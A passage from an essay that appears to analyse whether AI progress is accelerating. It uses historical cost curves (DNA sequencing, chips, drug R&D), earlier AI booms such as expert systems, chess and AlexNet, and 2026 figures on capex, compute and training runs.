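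A jump also differs from an acceleration, since a field can leap ahead and then continue at its old pace. Cases where the pace itself changed are more relevant to whether AI is speeding up. The record temperature at which a material superconducts (carries current without resistance) rose by 0.41 degrees a year until a new material appeared in 1987, and by 5.7 degrees a year afterwards. The doubling time of book production in Western Europe fell from 104 years to 43 around the invention of the printing press. Airspeed records rose by 16 miles an hour each year before 1956 and by 129 afterwards. The rapid rise in airspeed ended within about twenty years, and the jet speed record set in 1976 then stood for decades.

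### Regular progress and its causes

Many technologies have improved more regularly than stories about inventors suggest. In *Statistical Basis for Predicting Technological Progress*, Nagy, Farmer and colleagues (2013) collected the inflation-adjusted unit costs of 62 technologies, from beer to transistors, over periods of 10 to 39 years. They tested six proposed laws by hindcasting, which meant fitting each law to the data up to a past date and comparing its forecast with what happened next.

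Wright's law, which Theodore Wright proposed in 1936, gave the most accurate forecasts. It holds that cost falls by a fixed percentage each time the total number of units ever made doubles. A generalised Moore's law, in which cost falls by a fixed percentage each year, was nearly as accurate. The difference matters to investors because buying more of a product makes it cheaper sooner if production drives the fall in cost, but not if time alone does.

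The two laws forecast almost equally well because total production in nearly every case grew roughly exponentially. If total production grows by 20% a year and cost falls by 10% a year, production doubles every 3.8 years, and cost falls by a third in that time. "Cost falls 10% a year" and "cost falls by a third with each doubling of production" then describe the same data. Only a technology whose production suddenly grew much faster or slower could show which law was right, and Nagy and colleagues note that annual production rarely fell much in their records. *How well do experience curves predict technological progress?* (2017) again finds only a slight advantage for Wright's law, and finds that the two laws usually miss in the same direction and by similar amounts.

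The same difficulty affects the claim that compute drives AI progress. If compute grows exponentially and capability rises steadily, charting capability against either compute or time will show a strong correlation.

Regular progress is also less predictable than a smooth curve makes it look. Nagy and colleagues used data ending in 2009 to forecast that electricity from home solar panels would cost 6 cents per kilowatt-hour in 2020, with a typical error range of 3 to 12 cents. For 2030 they forecast 2 cents, with a range of 0.4 to 11 cents. The top of the range is four times the bottom in the first forecast and almost 28 times in the second, even though the method assumes the trend never changes.

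### How often an apparent break is noise

Farmer and Lafond (2015), in *How predictable is technological progress?*, treat a cost curve as a random walk with drift. If y is the logarithm of cost, then:

y(this year) = y(last year) + μ + n

Here μ is the drift, the average yearly change, and n is a random shock. In a random walk the shocks accumulate. If a factory fire raises a product's cost by 15% this year, next year's cost starts from that higher level and has no tendency to return to the old trend. A more common method fits a straight line to the logarithms and treats every departure from it as temporary. According to *Technological Parasitism* (2019), a discussion of ways to measure technical advance, Farmer and Lafond applied the random-walk model to 53 technologies.

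A random walk can spend years above or below its long-run trend without any change in the drift, and those years look like a break to someone who has drawn a straight line through the data. Suppose, for illustration, that a technology's cost falls by 10% a year on average, with independent yearly shocks that have a standard deviation of 15 percentage points. The difference between the average fall over five years and the average over the previous five then has a standard deviation of 15 × √(2/5), or about 9.5 points. In roughly one comparison out of seven, cost will appear to fall at least 10 points a year faster in the later period even though the drift is the same.

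With ten-year periods, the false alarm occurs in about one in fifteen comparisons. If the shocks were only 5 points, it would occur in fewer than one in a thousand, even with five-year periods. A researcher therefore needs to know how much a series normally fluctuates before interpreting a change of slope. False alarms become more frequent if good years tend to follow good years, or if the researcher tries every possible break date and reports the most striking one.

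### Chips: steady progress and growing effort

Moore's law for computer chips, which held for decades, is the best-known example of steady exponential progress. Bloom, Jones and colleagues (2020) found in *Are Ideas Getting Harder to Find?* that keeping up this pace came to require more than 18 times as many researchers as in the early 1970s. Over roughly four decades, research effort doubled about four times, while chip density doubled about twenty times at a fairly constant rate.

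Growth theory predicts that when ideas become harder to find, progress can hold steady even as the number of researchers grows. If Bloom and colleagues are right, progress would have slowed without the extra researchers, though nobody can observe what would have happened. The steadiness was also partly deliberate, because chip companies published roadmaps with targets for each new generation and then spent what they thought it would take to reach them.

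Bloom and colleagues divide the percentage growth in chip density by the number of researchers, and by that measure each researcher today achieves about an eighteenth of what one did in the early 1970s. A critic could object that counting transistors instead reverses the result. Twenty doublings make density about a million times greater, so each researcher now adds more than 50,000 times as many transistors per chip as in the early 1970s. The percentage is the better measure if people value each doubling about equally, but not if the benefits grow in proportion to the number of transistors.

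### DNA sequencing: a real break that ended

The US National Human Genome Research Institute (NHGRI) has tracked the cost of reading a human-sized genome since 2001. The figures below come from a table in Wetterstrand and LoTempio's *The NHGRI Genome Sequencing Cost Curve*, and the average time for the cost to halve is calculated from them.

| Period | Cost at start | Cost at end | Average time to halve |
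|---|---|---|---|
| September 2001 to October 2007 | $95.3 million | $7.1 million | 20 months |
| October 2007 to October 2011 | $7.1 million | $7,743 | 5 months |
| October 2011 to May 2022 | $7,743 | $562 | 34 months |

DNA sequencing costs began falling faster in January 2008, when the sequencing centres switched to a new generation of machines. Costs had been falling slightly faster than Moore's law, and for the next four years they fell about four times as fast as before. A change that large shows up with any reasonable choice of curve.

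The record also includes a brief spurt that could have been mistaken for a lasting acceleration. The cost of sequencing a genome halved between October 2003 and April 2004, from $40 million to $20 million, but fell by only 9% over the next six months. In 2008, the cost more than halved in each of two successive quarters, was down 95% after a year, and continued to fall quickly. One year of data was enough to distinguish this lasting acceleration from the earlier spurt because the change was so large. Detecting a 25% or 50% increase in the rate of progress would have taken much longer.

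Increased public spending on sequencing did not cause the break. NHGRI's budget for its sequencing centres peaked at $199.3 million in 2002 and had fallen to about $123 million by 2008. But this budget paid for running machines and excludes what companies spent inventing them. NHGRI's cost figures also exclude the development of better sequencing methods. So a new method produced an acceleration while the programme's budget shrank, but these figures don't show how much private investment the method needed.

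The measure of cost per genome also changed in 2008, when NHGRI began assuming that scientists already had a reference human genome to guide the assembly, which makes the job easier. But the new machines read shorter fragments, and NHGRI raised the number of times they must cover the genome from 6 to as many as 30. These adjustments could shift the cost severalfold, but it fell about 900-fold in four years.

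People who extrapolated from the rapid period were soon wrong. *Sequencing the Connectome*, a 2012 proposal to map the brain's wiring by sequencing DNA, accepted that such a rate couldn't last indefinitely but suggested that commercial pressure might well cut costs by another factor of 100 or more within a few years. Nearly eleven years after the last figure the proposal used, the cost of a genome had fallen about 19-fold. The proposal also overstated the earlier rate of improvement. It gave the rate as 15-fold a year, based on a thousandfold fall between January 2008 and July 2011, but it counted that interval as two and a half years instead of three and a half. The correct rate is about sevenfold a year. The history of sequencing costs is close to Mokyr's pattern, with one radical change followed by rapid improvement and then a slower fall in cost.

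### Drug discovery: more money for each result

Cheaper sequencing should have helped people discover drugs, as should faster chemical screening and better computers. But according to Scannell, in *Eroom's Law and the decline in the productivity of biopharmaceutical R&D*, the number of new drugs that US regulators approved per billion dollars of research spending, adjusted for inflation, fell about a hundredfold between 1950 and 2010. That is a halving roughly every nine years. ("Eroom" is Moore spelled backwards.)

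Drug approvals stayed at roughly 20 to 30 a year until about 2010, so the decline in new drugs per dollar came from rising spending. Extra research effort had sustained exponential improvement in chips, but in medicine it produced about the same number of new drugs each year.

Scannell offers two connected explanations. When a patent expires, the drug becomes cheap and still works as well as before, so any new drug for the same disease has to compete with it. Generic drugs made up about a third of US prescriptions in 1994 and now make up more than 90%. Research therefore moves to diseases that past methods failed to treat, such as advanced Alzheimer's. For those diseases, researchers lack animal or laboratory tests that reliably predict what will work in patients, so screening a hundred times as many chemicals doesn't help much.

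If Scannell is right, a tool can improve dramatically while the final result barely changes, because another step in the process limits the overall rate of progress. McCarthy made the same kind of objection to Moravec.

Drug approvals per dollar began to rise modestly around 2010, and the yearly number of approvals has since roughly doubled. Whether this counts as a recovery depends on how much the new drugs improve health. More of them treat rare diseases, which have fewer patients. Scannell adds that an approval today isn't equivalent to one in the 1960s, and that a few drugs matter far more than the rest. Healthy years gained would be a better measure, but nobody can calculate it precisely.

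### Using these methods on AI

The warship and drug approval cases are further reasons to agree on a measure in advance. A forecaster would also specify the curve that represents unchanged progress and how large a change would count as a break. By Kuhn's argument, a revolution in methods could make the chosen measure irrelevant, so a second measure from outside AI is also useful.

Forecasters also need to compare inputs with output over time. If the pace of AI progress rises just after spending starts to grow faster, money is a plausible cause. If the pace rises while spending grows as before, a new method is a more likely cause, as with DNA sequencing in 2008. If the pace stays constant while budgets multiply, the pattern would resemble Moore's law. None of these patterns proves causation, because spending and production usually rise together over time. The best evidence would come from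 periods when compute growth changed sharply for reasons unrelated to AI's prospects, such as a chip shortage.

The time needed to confirm a break depends on its size and on how much the series normally varies. A tenfold change in pace would be obvious within a year or so. A doubling could take several years to confirm if the scores of new models vary as much as the costs in the random-walk example. Even stronger evidence is needed if the break date was chosen after seeing the data.

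Historians can date a rapid period differently depending on whether they study a technology's invention or its use. Sequencing costs fell more slowly after 2011, yet Wetterstrand and LoTempio report that the centres' output kept growing, and that they went from counting DNA in millions of bases to billions in 2015 and trillions by 2017. Historians would date the rapid period to between 2008 and 2011 if they looked only at the machines, but would extend it for years if they looked at what biologists did with them. If AI follows the same course, its use could spread fastest after progress in the models has slowed, and rising sales in those years would be poor evidence that AGI was getting closer.

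## What earlier AI booms show about money and progress

AI has had surges of money and computing power before. Governments and companies spent heavily on expert systems in the 1980s. Chess programmers had some of the best hardware of each decade until IBM's Deep Blue beat the world champion in 1997. In 2012, AlexNet made image recognition much more accurate. We can compare these episodes by how much money came in, how much compute researchers had, what measurably improved, and what lasted.

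### Expert systems and the governments that backed them

An expert system is a program that imitates a specialist's reasoning in one field. Programmers interview the specialist and write down facts and if–then rules, which a part of the program called the inference engine applies to new cases. In the 1960s, Edward Feigenbaum and his colleagues at Stanford built DENDRAL, which many people consider the first expert system, to identify molecules from laboratory measurements.

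By the early 1980s these programs had paying customers. *Strategic Computing* (Roland and Shiman, 2002), a history of the US government programme of that name, reports that Digital Equipment Corporation used one, XCON, to configure computers for its customers and estimated that it saved $40 million a year. Start-ups lured students out of graduate school. Other firms sold Lisp machines, computers designed to run the programming language most AI researchers used, and had shipped perhaps 7,000 by 1988.

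Governments supplied much of the money. Japan's Fifth Generation project ran from 1982 to 1992 and aimed to build parallel computers that reasoned by formal logic. It cost ¥54.15 billion (about $417 million) and employed around 100 young engineers, according to Ishikawa (1993), *A Retrospective and Prospects of the Fifth Generation Computer Project*. Partly in response, the US Defense Department's research agency, DARPA, spent an extra $1 billion on computing between 1983 and 1993 through its Strategic Computing programme, which aimed for machine intelligence. DARPA's yearly support for AI rose from $14 million to $44 million, and one observer saw a risk of having more money than scientists.

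The AI research community was already growing steadily in the 1970s, before the government-funded bubble of the 1980s, according to *How the AI Boom Went Bust* in Communications of the ACM. This is compatible with Moravec's account of the same years, since a research community can grow while its computers stay slow.

DARPA's planners thought slow machines had held expert systems back. Existing systems had about 2,000 rules and applied 50 to 100 of them a second. The plan called for systems with 30,000 rules that could apply 12,000 a second, on hardware that could do a billion floating-point operations a second by 1992.

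But people had to write the rules, and a faster computer wouldn't shorten the interviews this required. MYCIN, a medical system of the early 1970s, took twenty person-years to reach 475 rules, or about 24 per person per year. At that rate, 30,000 rules would take more than 1,200 person-years. DARPA therefore paid two start-ups, Teknowledge and IntelliCorp, to develop general-purpose tools that people could load with knowledge from any field. Teknowledge delivered its tool late and couldn't sell it. IntelliCorp's researchers built many of the parts but never got them all to work together. Both companies largely went back to customised work for individual clients.

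Jack Schwartz, who took over DARPA's computing office in 1987, had a more basic objection. He thought expert systems worked because clever programmers had narrowed the problem, and that nobody had found general principles behind them. If he was right, work on one system contributed little to the next. Rules for identifying molecules, for example, don't help with configuring computers.

The best explanation for why commercial demand didn't produce lasting acceleration is that revenue paid for more rules rather than a better way of getting them. Demand didn't vanish, and the US Commerce Department still put the world market for AI systems at about $900 million in 1994. Lisp machines, however, lost their market because general-purpose workstations overtook them. Senator notes in *Implications for AI Research* that the busts after such booms hurt research funding as well as commercial investment.

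*ARPA and SCI*, a review of Roland and Shiman's book, points out that expert systems still didn't scale after hardware became thousands and then millions of times faster. This is fairly strong evidence against the idea that they needed only more compute than the 1980s could offer.

A comparison inside Strategic Computing says more about methods. DARPA funded speech recognition and computer vision in the same years, with a similar number of contractors. The speech researchers used statistics. Their programs estimated which speech sound had probably produced a stretch of signal and which words tend to follow one another, so that after "turn" they would choose "right" over "write". By the end they had systems that recognised 10,000 words of continuous speech from any speaker, and had beaten the plan's numerical targets. Vision researchers had hoped for a standard procedure that would turn the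 signals from a camera into an understanding of the scene, and never found one. Roland and Shiman judge that extra computing power made a significant difference in speech and that vision responded to it least of all. Speech researchers had a method that could use the machines. (Vision may also have been much further from having enough compute, so the comparison isn't perfectly clean.)

Much of what survived had not been DARPA's goal. Parallel computing became the focus of the successor programme, and MOSIS, a subsidised service that made chips designed by students and researchers, handled as many as 1,880 projects a year. A logistics planner called DART helped the US military in the 1991 Gulf War. *ARPA and SCI* cites a claim by DARPA's own director that DART repaid thirty years of the agency's AI spending within months. The Fifth Generation project had a similar result. It failed commercially,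 but Bibel (1992), in *Evaluation Report on the FGCS Project*, credited it with large gains from parallel computing.

Any such list may be too short, because people tend to stop calling a technique AI once it works. Phillips (1999) titled a thesis on the companies of the period *If It Works, It's Not AI*. Allen Newell, one of the field's founders, helped develop a system for running an aircraft carrier below decks, and answered "none" when a colleague asked how much AI was in it.

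### Computer chess

Computer chess had no programme budget on that scale. Manufacturers lent their best machines for publicity, as Moravec described, and IBM employed the small team that built Deep Blue. But the progress of chess programs is unusually well recorded, because they have played rated opponents since the 1960s.

A chess program looks ahead through possible moves and scores the positions it reaches. A ply is one move by one player. If each side has ten plausible moves, each extra ply takes ten times as much compute, so the program scores 10,000 positions to look four plies ahead and a million to look six. Ken Thompson, who built the chess machine Belle, found by experiment that an extra ply was worth about 200 Elo points, according to *On the Impact of Information Technologies on Society* (2012). The Deep Blue team used a similar figure, 200 points for each tenfold increase in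 speed, when planning its hardware.

Each doubling of compute thus adds roughly the same number of rating points. Thompson, Ge and Manso (2022), in *The Importance of (Exponentially More) Computing Power*, tested this on chess programs from 1957 to 2019. The programs' computing power grew by about 38% a year, and their ratings rose by an average of 37.6 points a year. A tenfold increase in compute was associated with 242 more points, about half the gap between a master and a grandmaster. As with computer vision in the opening table, inputs grew exponentially while progress on the usual scale was steady.

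It is harder to say how much of the rise came from better search and evaluation. Thompson and colleagues find that differences in compute account for 88% of the variation in ratings, but programmers were improving their methods during the same decades, so we can't conclude that hardware caused 88% of the progress.

Katja Grace got a different split in 2013 by estimating how much progress hardware should have produced and attributing the rest to software. *Measuring the Algorithmic Efficiency of Neural Networks* (2020) reports that, across chess and several other fields, she put the gains from better algorithms at 50% to 100% of the gains from hardware. That would make hardware responsible for half to two-thirds of the total. Grace warned that her figures for algorithms were probably too high, because people notice and measure the problems that are improving quickly.

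Running new software on an old machine is more informative. Thompson and colleagues cite a study that found a modern chess program would have played at Kasparov's level on a single 1994 personal computer. Deep Blue needed 480 special-purpose processors examining 200 million positions a second. In chess, then, McCarthy was right in hindsight that existing computers were already powerful enough. But programmers might not have been able to write the modern program in 1994, because they now refine chess software by having it play huge numbers of test games on fast machines. Old programs also play much better on new hardware, so both software and hardware contributed to progress.

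Critics objected that all this taught researchers little about general intelligence, and the board game Go was an early test of that objection. After each player has moved once, there are 400 possible positions in chess and about 130,000 in Go. Deep Blue's methods worked so poorly in Go that in 1997 the astrophysicist Piet Hut thought a computer might need a hundred years to beat the best humans. AlphaGo did it in 2016, with neural networks that had learned to judge positions and roughly 7,500 times Deep Blue's computing power. AlphaGo still used tree search, as Deep Blue had, but most of the chess knowledge built into Deep Blue was of no further use.

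### AlexNet and the graphics chip

By the 2000s, researchers had known for years how to train neural networks on images, and had used them to read handwritten digits, but they lacked cheap computing power. IEEE Spectrum's *The Turbulent Past and Uncertain Future of Artificial Intelligence* observes that the cheap computers that replaced expert systems eventually gave researchers enough power to run networks with many layers. Graphics chips, which perform many simple calculations at once, provided much more. Buyers of computer games paid for most of their development. Public money had helped at the start, since MOSIS was involved in work on an early graphics chip, the Geometry Engine.

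The other new ingredient was ImageNet, a large public collection of labelled photographs that Jia Deng and colleagues presented in 2009. From 2010 researchers competed each year to classify its images into 1,000 categories, with about 1.2 million examples for training. The main measure was the error rate, the share of test images for which a program's five best guesses didn't include the right label. The winning entry's error rate was 28.2% in 2010 and 25.8% in 2011. In 2012 Alex Krizhevsky, Ilya Sutskever and Geoffrey Hinton of the University of Toronto cut it to 15.3% with AlexNet, while the best rival entry had 26.2%. They trained AlexNet on two gaming graphics cards that cost about $500 each.

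One way to judge which ingredient was decisive is to imagine taking each away.

The training run would have been impractical without the chips. OpenAI calculated that it took about 5 × 10¹⁷ operations. The machine that DARPA planned for 1992, which was to perform a billion operations a second, would have needed about fifteen years, even at perfect efficiency. By 1997 the largest supercomputer could perform a trillion operations a second and might have finished the run in under a week, but its owners were unlikely to make it available for an experiment that might well fail.

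Without ImageNet, AlexNet would probably have memorised its training examples. It had 60 million adjustable weights, and most earlier collections contained only tens of thousands of labelled images. Even with ImageNet's 1.2 million images, the Toronto group had to add shifted and mirrored copies and switch off random parts of the network during training to prevent memorisation.

Without the neural network, the result would have been similar to those of the other teams in 2012. They had the same photographs and could have bought the same graphics cards, but their error stayed around 26%.

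AlexNet beat its rivals in 2012 because of its method, but neural networks hadn't won twenty years earlier because they lacked the necessary chips and data. Chips were probably the most important factor in the timing, since a determined university group could collect and label photographs, but no university could have paid to develop successive generations of graphics processors. Commercial investment therefore sped up AI, though hardly any of the money was meant for AI.

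Most of the money for AI itself came after AlexNet's result in 2012. Google won the main classification contest in 2014 and Microsoft in 2015, by which time the error was down to 3.6%. The error had fallen by about 8% in the year before AlexNet, and it fell by an average of 38% a year in the three years after. So the one-off jump was followed by faster improvement than before, at least in percentage terms. In percentage points, falls as large as the one in 2012 couldn't have continued for long, because so little error was left. As in DNA sequencing, a new method came first and rapid improvement followed. The contest results can't show how much slower the improvement would have been without the companies, because people had also just learned which method to improve.

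### The first-step fallacy

*Why AI is Harder Than We Think* (2021) recalls that people hailed IBM's chess computer Deep Blue as the first step of an AI revolution. The philosopher Hubert Dreyfus had long criticised this kind of praise. He called it the first-step fallacy, borrowing a term from the logician Yehoshua Bar-Hillel. The fallacy is to assume that all work on machine intelligence lies along one line with true AI at the end, so that any improvement, however small, brings true AI nearer. Dreyfus's brother Stuart, an engineer, compared it to claiming that the first monkey to climb a tree was making progress toward landing on the moon.

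The argument also applies to speed. A monkey that climbs trees twice as fast as it did last year is no closer to the moon, and faster measured progress on a narrow task may likewise have no bearing on AGI. Dreyfus thought common sense was the obstacle that kept surprising programmers.

AlexNet doesn't fit his argument well, because it was a narrow success that led to broader ones. Researchers soon used deep networks and graphics chips for speech and translation, and eventually for today's language models. Nobody could have predicted that from AlexNet's error rate. Unlike XCON and Deep Blue, AlexNet used a method that other people could apply to new problems without starting again. This suggests testing a claimed first step by checking how much of the work has to be redone when the task changes.

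Today's models do well on this test, as their defenders emphasize. In 2023 Sébastien Bubeck and colleagues argued that GPT-4 showed "sparks" of general intelligence because it could solve new problems in mathematics, coding, medicine and law. XCON's designers would have needed a separate program for each field. When a single system improves at many unrelated tasks at once, it is much harder to argue that its progress is narrow.

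But training data alone could explain this breadth. *The Rise and Fall of G in AGI* (2026) recounts AI researcher François Chollet's 2019 argument that benchmarks measure skill, which developers can produce with enough training data without giving the system any general ability to reason. A model trained on medical, legal and mathematical text could then improve in all three fields for three separate reasons. Improvement on many benchmarks doesn't answer this objection, but strong results on problems new to the model do count against it. The saturation of FrontierMath's hardest tier, for which mathematicians wrote original problems, is serious evidence of this kind, though it comes from a single field with definite answers. Dreyfus's worry has therefore lost much of its force as a claim that models have only narrow skills, but less as a claim that they all lack something necessary for AGI.

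### How far three cases can go

Strategic Computing and the Fifth Generation project had money and growing computing power but didn't reach machine intelligence, so those inputs aren't sufficient. AlexNet shows that a small team can change the field without a large AI budget of its own. These three cases are counterexamples to sweeping claims, so they don't measure how much an extra billion dollars helps on average.

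A single failed project is especially weak evidence about whether funding helps. Roland and Shiman suggest that perhaps 85% of what DARPA attempts fails. Suppose, for illustration, that generous funding triples a project's chance of success, from 5% to 15%. Its failure rate would still be 85%, not much below the 95% rate without that funding.

The choice of cases adds a bias. People remember expert systems because they collapsed, and chess and AlexNet because they succeeded. Projects that received little money and failed are missing from the record, as are well-funded ones that made ordinary progress. In *Billion-buck voyage into unknown*, Bowen contrasts Strategic Computing's huge spending on AI with Tim Berners-Lee's development of the World Wide Web with almost no funding. But Bowen could pick the web only because it had succeeded, unlike countless other projects with little funding. Sutton's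 four examples of computation succeeding have the same weakness.

A fairer sample would include every project funded at a given time, chosen before anyone knew the results. Strategic Computing comes close, because DARPA committed to speech, vision, expert systems and parallel computers at the outset. So the contrast between speech and vision is better evidence about money and methods than the more famous contrast between expert systems and AlexNet.

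## How fast spending and computing have grown

DARPA's Strategic Computing programme spent an extra $1 billion over ten years. Ignoring inflation, Amazon alone spent that much on buildings and equipment about every 28 hours in the third quarter of 2026. AI clearly has far more funding than in earlier booms, but whether its inputs are accelerating depends on their growth rates.

### Capital spending

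Capital expenditure (capex) is company spending on lasting assets, here mainly data centres and chips. By Epoch AI's count, Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle owned 71% of the world's AI compute at the end of 2025, so their capex covers most of the build-out. The table covers all but Oracle. Most of the figures come from Fitzgerald's *Follow the CAPEX* (2026), which compiled them from company results. Microsoft's quarterly figure comes from Finance.ua's *Техногиганты потеряли $900 млрд капитализации из-за ИИ*, a Russian-language summary of Financial Times reporting, and its growth rate is calculated from the other numbers.

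| Company | Capex, Q3 2026 ($ billion) | Growth on Q3 2025 | Plan for 2026, as of January ($ billion) | Plan for 2026, as of October ($ billion) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Amazon | 78.7 | 118% | 200 | 220 |
| Google | 51.4 | 114% | 175–185 | 195–205 |
| Microsoft | 45.2 | about 30% | 140+ (Fitzgerald's estimate) | 170 |
| Meta | 34.9 | 80% | 115–135 | 135–145 |
| Total | 210 | 84% | 640+ | 720–740 |

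Growth over the past year was faster than before. Epoch AI found from company filings that the capex of these four companies and Oracle grew about 70% a year between the second quarter of 2023 and the first quarter of 2026, which is slower than the four companies' 84% rise. *Yapay zekâ için servet harcadılar! 9 ayda 497 milyar dolarlık yatırım*, a Turkish news report, gives a larger increase of 93% for the first nine months of 2026, from $257.4 billion to $496.7 billion. Meta's capex rose about 84% in 2025, and its 2026 plan would roughly double it.

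The acceleration is harder to see over a longer period. Fitzgerald's figures imply that the four companies spent about $250 billion in 2024. If they spend $720–740 billion in 2026, their capex will have grown by about 71% a year since 2024, almost exactly the rate Epoch AI found. One year above the trend may be a real acceleration or the kind of run that often occurs by chance.

These figures are among the more reliable ones in the debate about AI, but auditors don't fully check the companies' quarterly results as they do the annual accounts, and spending plans can change. Microsoft cut its 2026 plan by $5 billion in October because suppliers were late in delivering computing capacity. Sources also define spending differently. Fitzgerald's figure for Amazon includes finance leases (long rentals that accountants treat much like purchases), while the Financial Times gives $75.8 billion. Some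 of the money has little to do with AI. About $51 billion of Amazon's $79 billion went to AWS, its cloud computing business, and the rest to its other operations.

### Revenue, chips and training runs

The next table compares capex with five other series. The revenue figures come from 80,000 Hours, and the figures for chips, data centres and training runs come from Epoch AI, mostly from its *Trends in AI* (2026).

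| Series | Growth | Is the growth rate rising? | Kind of figure |
|---|---|---|---|
| Capex of the largest companies | 70% a year, mid-2023 to early 2026 | Probably, in 2026 | Company filings and results |
| Revenue from frontier AI | 3x in 2024, 4.7x in 2025, 5.5x so far in 2026 | Yes | Company statements and press reports |
| Computing power of AI chips sold each quarter | 6x in 2023, 2.5x a year since 2024 | No, it fell | Estimates |
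| Training compute of frontier language models | 5x a year since 2020 | No clear change | Estimates |
| Largest AI data centre | 3.3x a year since August 2024 | No clear change | Estimates |
| Chip performance per dollar | 1.5x a year since 2023 | Uneven | Estimates |

Revenue has accelerated most clearly, but the figures are among the least reliable. 80,000 Hours puts revenue at around $100 billion a year, based on extending recent sales over a full year. OpenAI and Anthropic were still private during these years, so outsiders had to rely on the companies' own announcements and on press reports, which often cite unnamed people. Growth of 5.5-fold a year can't last long, because it would take revenue to $10 trillion, nearly a tenth of today's world output, in under three years.

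Growth in the supply of new chips has slowed. The computing power of the chips sold each quarter grew about sixfold in 2023, after the release of ChatGPT and GPT-4, and has grown about 2.5-fold a year since 2024. Epoch AI sees some evidence of a further slowdown, but it isn't statistically significant and may only reflect the wait for Nvidia's next generation of chips.

Two other numbers make the 2.5-fold rate more believable. If spending grows 70% a year and each dollar buys 49% more performance each year, computing power should grow by 1.7 × 1.49, or about 2.5-fold. Most of the growth therefore comes from spending more money. Performance per dollar takes about 1.7 years to double, and it improves in spurts. It was nearly flat until mid-2024 and then roughly doubled as buyers switched to Nvidia's Blackwell chips. (Chips may be improving faster at some of the work that matters. According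 to Epoch AI's *Data Insights*, the world's capacity to run AI agents grew 4.6-fold in a year, while computing power grew 2.6-fold.)

The compute used to train frontier language models has doubled about every 5.2 months since 2020, or grown about fivefold a year (Epoch AI's 90% confidence interval is four- to sixfold). That is slower than the 3.4-month doubling OpenAI found for 2012 to 2018, or more than elevenfold a year. Training costs have risen 3.5-fold a year and computing performance per dollar has risen 49% a year. Together these imply 5.2-fold annual growth in compute, close to the measured rate. On a logarithmic scale, about three quarters of the growth in training compute comes from higher spending and one quarter from cheaper computing.

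The largest data centres have grown at a fairly even pace. Epoch AI measures them in H100 equivalents, the number of Nvidia's H100 chips that would provide the same computing power. The largest had 80,000 in August 2024, 200,000 in February 2025, 470,000 that December and 760,000 in May 2026. By November 2026 the record was 1.5 million, at Colossus 2 in Memphis, owned by SpaceXAI, which makes the Grok models. The record has doubled about every seven months. An older Epoch AI series for AI supercomputers doubled every nine months, but it covers individual computers rather than whole sites, so the difference is weak evidence of a speed-up.

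The known plans point to slower growth. Epoch AI expects Meta's Hyperion to reach 3.7 million H100 equivalents by January 2028, which would mean doubling about every eleven months from Colossus 2's current size. Another company could still announce a larger site, but a one-gigawatt site takes about two years to build.

### How revenue and expectations pay for computing

Better models earn revenue that pays for more compute, which helps build better models. AI companies rent much of this compute from cloud providers such as Amazon and Microsoft. When a software firm pays for a coding assistant, for example, the AI company spends part of the money on renting chips. The cloud provider's sales rise, and it builds more data centres.

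Recent cloud sales suggest that spending on computing is bringing in revenue. *Big Tech’s US$750 billion AI bet collides with slowing growth* (The Business Times, 2026) reports that in the third quarter of 2026, sales grew 48% at Microsoft's Azure and 39% at AWS, and more than doubled at Google's cloud business. But AI companies are among these providers' customers and pay partly with investors' money, so some of this growth reflects investors' expectations rather than public demand.

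Companies have to order data centres long before anyone pays to use them, so their spending depends on how much demand they expect. At the end of September 2026, Google had committed to $924 billion of future purchases, several times its capital spending for the year. Such commitments make a sudden fall in spending less likely, but they will be expensive if demand is lower than expected.

Capex is growing faster than the operating cash that funds it. In the first nine months of 2026, the four companies' operations brought in $498 billion, up 24% from a year earlier, while their capex rose 93%. Operating cash exceeded capex by $1.3 billion, down from $144.3 billion a year earlier. Google and Meta stopped buying back their own shares, after spending more than $66 billion on buybacks in the same months of 2025. According to Finance.ua, Google's parent company, Alphabet, plans to sell $85 billion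 of securities, and Meta plans to issue $95 billion with support from Nvidia, AMD and Broadcom. All three make AI chips, so their sales would depend partly on their willingness to help finance them.

AI can also weaken the older businesses that pay for it. The Business Times reports that Google's AI search feature has made its search business less profitable, and that Alphabet's shares lost nearly $500 billion in value after its results, a record fall. Alphabet still kept its spending plan. A falling share price makes it harder to raise money by selling shares, but a profitable company can ignore its investors for some time.

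### When a larger budget doesn't mean a larger training run

OpenAI used to increase training compute about a hundredfold with each whole-number generation of its GPT models. But according to Epoch AI's *Why GPT-5 used less training compute than GPT-4.5* (2025), GPT-5 probably used less than GPT-4.5. Transformer's *Where have the really big AI models gone?* calculates that on the old trend, the first stage of GPT-5's training would have required about 10²⁷ operations. That is twice Epoch AI's estimate for all of Grok 4's training, the largest run Epoch AI had identified.

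The explanation is how OpenAI divided the training between pretraining and post-training. In pretraining, a model learns to predict text. Post-training then improves it, often through reinforcement learning, in which the model attempts problems and a program strengthens whatever led to correct answers. Until 2024, developers typically used about a hundred times as much compute for pretraining as for post-training. New methods then made post-training far more productive. In Epoch AI's illustration, developers could now match a model that had needed $200 million of pretraining and $2 million of post-training by spending only $20 million on pretraining and the same $2 million on post-training.

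OpenAI could have applied the new methods to a model as large as GPT-4.5. Epoch AI thinks this would have taken too much time, data and experimental compute when Anthropic's models were already beating OpenAI's at coding. If so, commercial competition made OpenAI's training run smaller. But the company's total spending on research compute rose from about $5 billion in 2024 to a projected $9 billion in 2025.

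GPT-5 was an extreme case, but most of the best models released in the two and a half years after GPT-4 also used less than three times its training compute. Fivefold growth a year would have meant more than fifty times. The largest training runs and the best models can follow different trends because the models with the most training compute weren't always the best. Meta's Llama 4 Behemoth, for example, used more but didn't clearly beat its rivals. Hanson's question to Moravec about whose computer matters therefore still applies.

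Epoch AI expected large training runs to return because post-training compute was growing so fast that it would soon make up much of the total. After that, it could grow only as fast as the whole budget. 80,000 Hours reports that reinforcement learning now uses most training compute, and that a much larger pretraining run is the leading explanation for the unusually strong results of Mythos, a 2026 model from Anthropic. That fits Epoch AI's forecast, but outsiders are still inferring the size of these runs.

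### Training, experiments and serving customers

AI companies use compute for experiments and other research, for the final training runs that produce the models they release, and for inference, which mostly means serving customers. Epoch AI estimated that OpenAI spent about $5 billion on compute for research and development in 2024 and $1.8 billion on compute for inference. Only around $500 million of the research and development spending went to final training runs. Those runs made up about 7% of all compute spending, and inference about a quarter. The remaining two thirds went to experiments, generating training data, and models that OpenAI never released.

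These numbers are rough. The totals come from documents that OpenAI gave to investors in September 2024 and that journalists later saw, so they include a projection for the last months of the year. Epoch AI estimated the cost of GPT-4.5's training run by assuming that 40,000 to 100,000 H100s ran for 90 to 165 days, at $1.50 to $3 per chip per hour. The lowest values give a cost of about $130 million, and the highest give about $1.2 billion.

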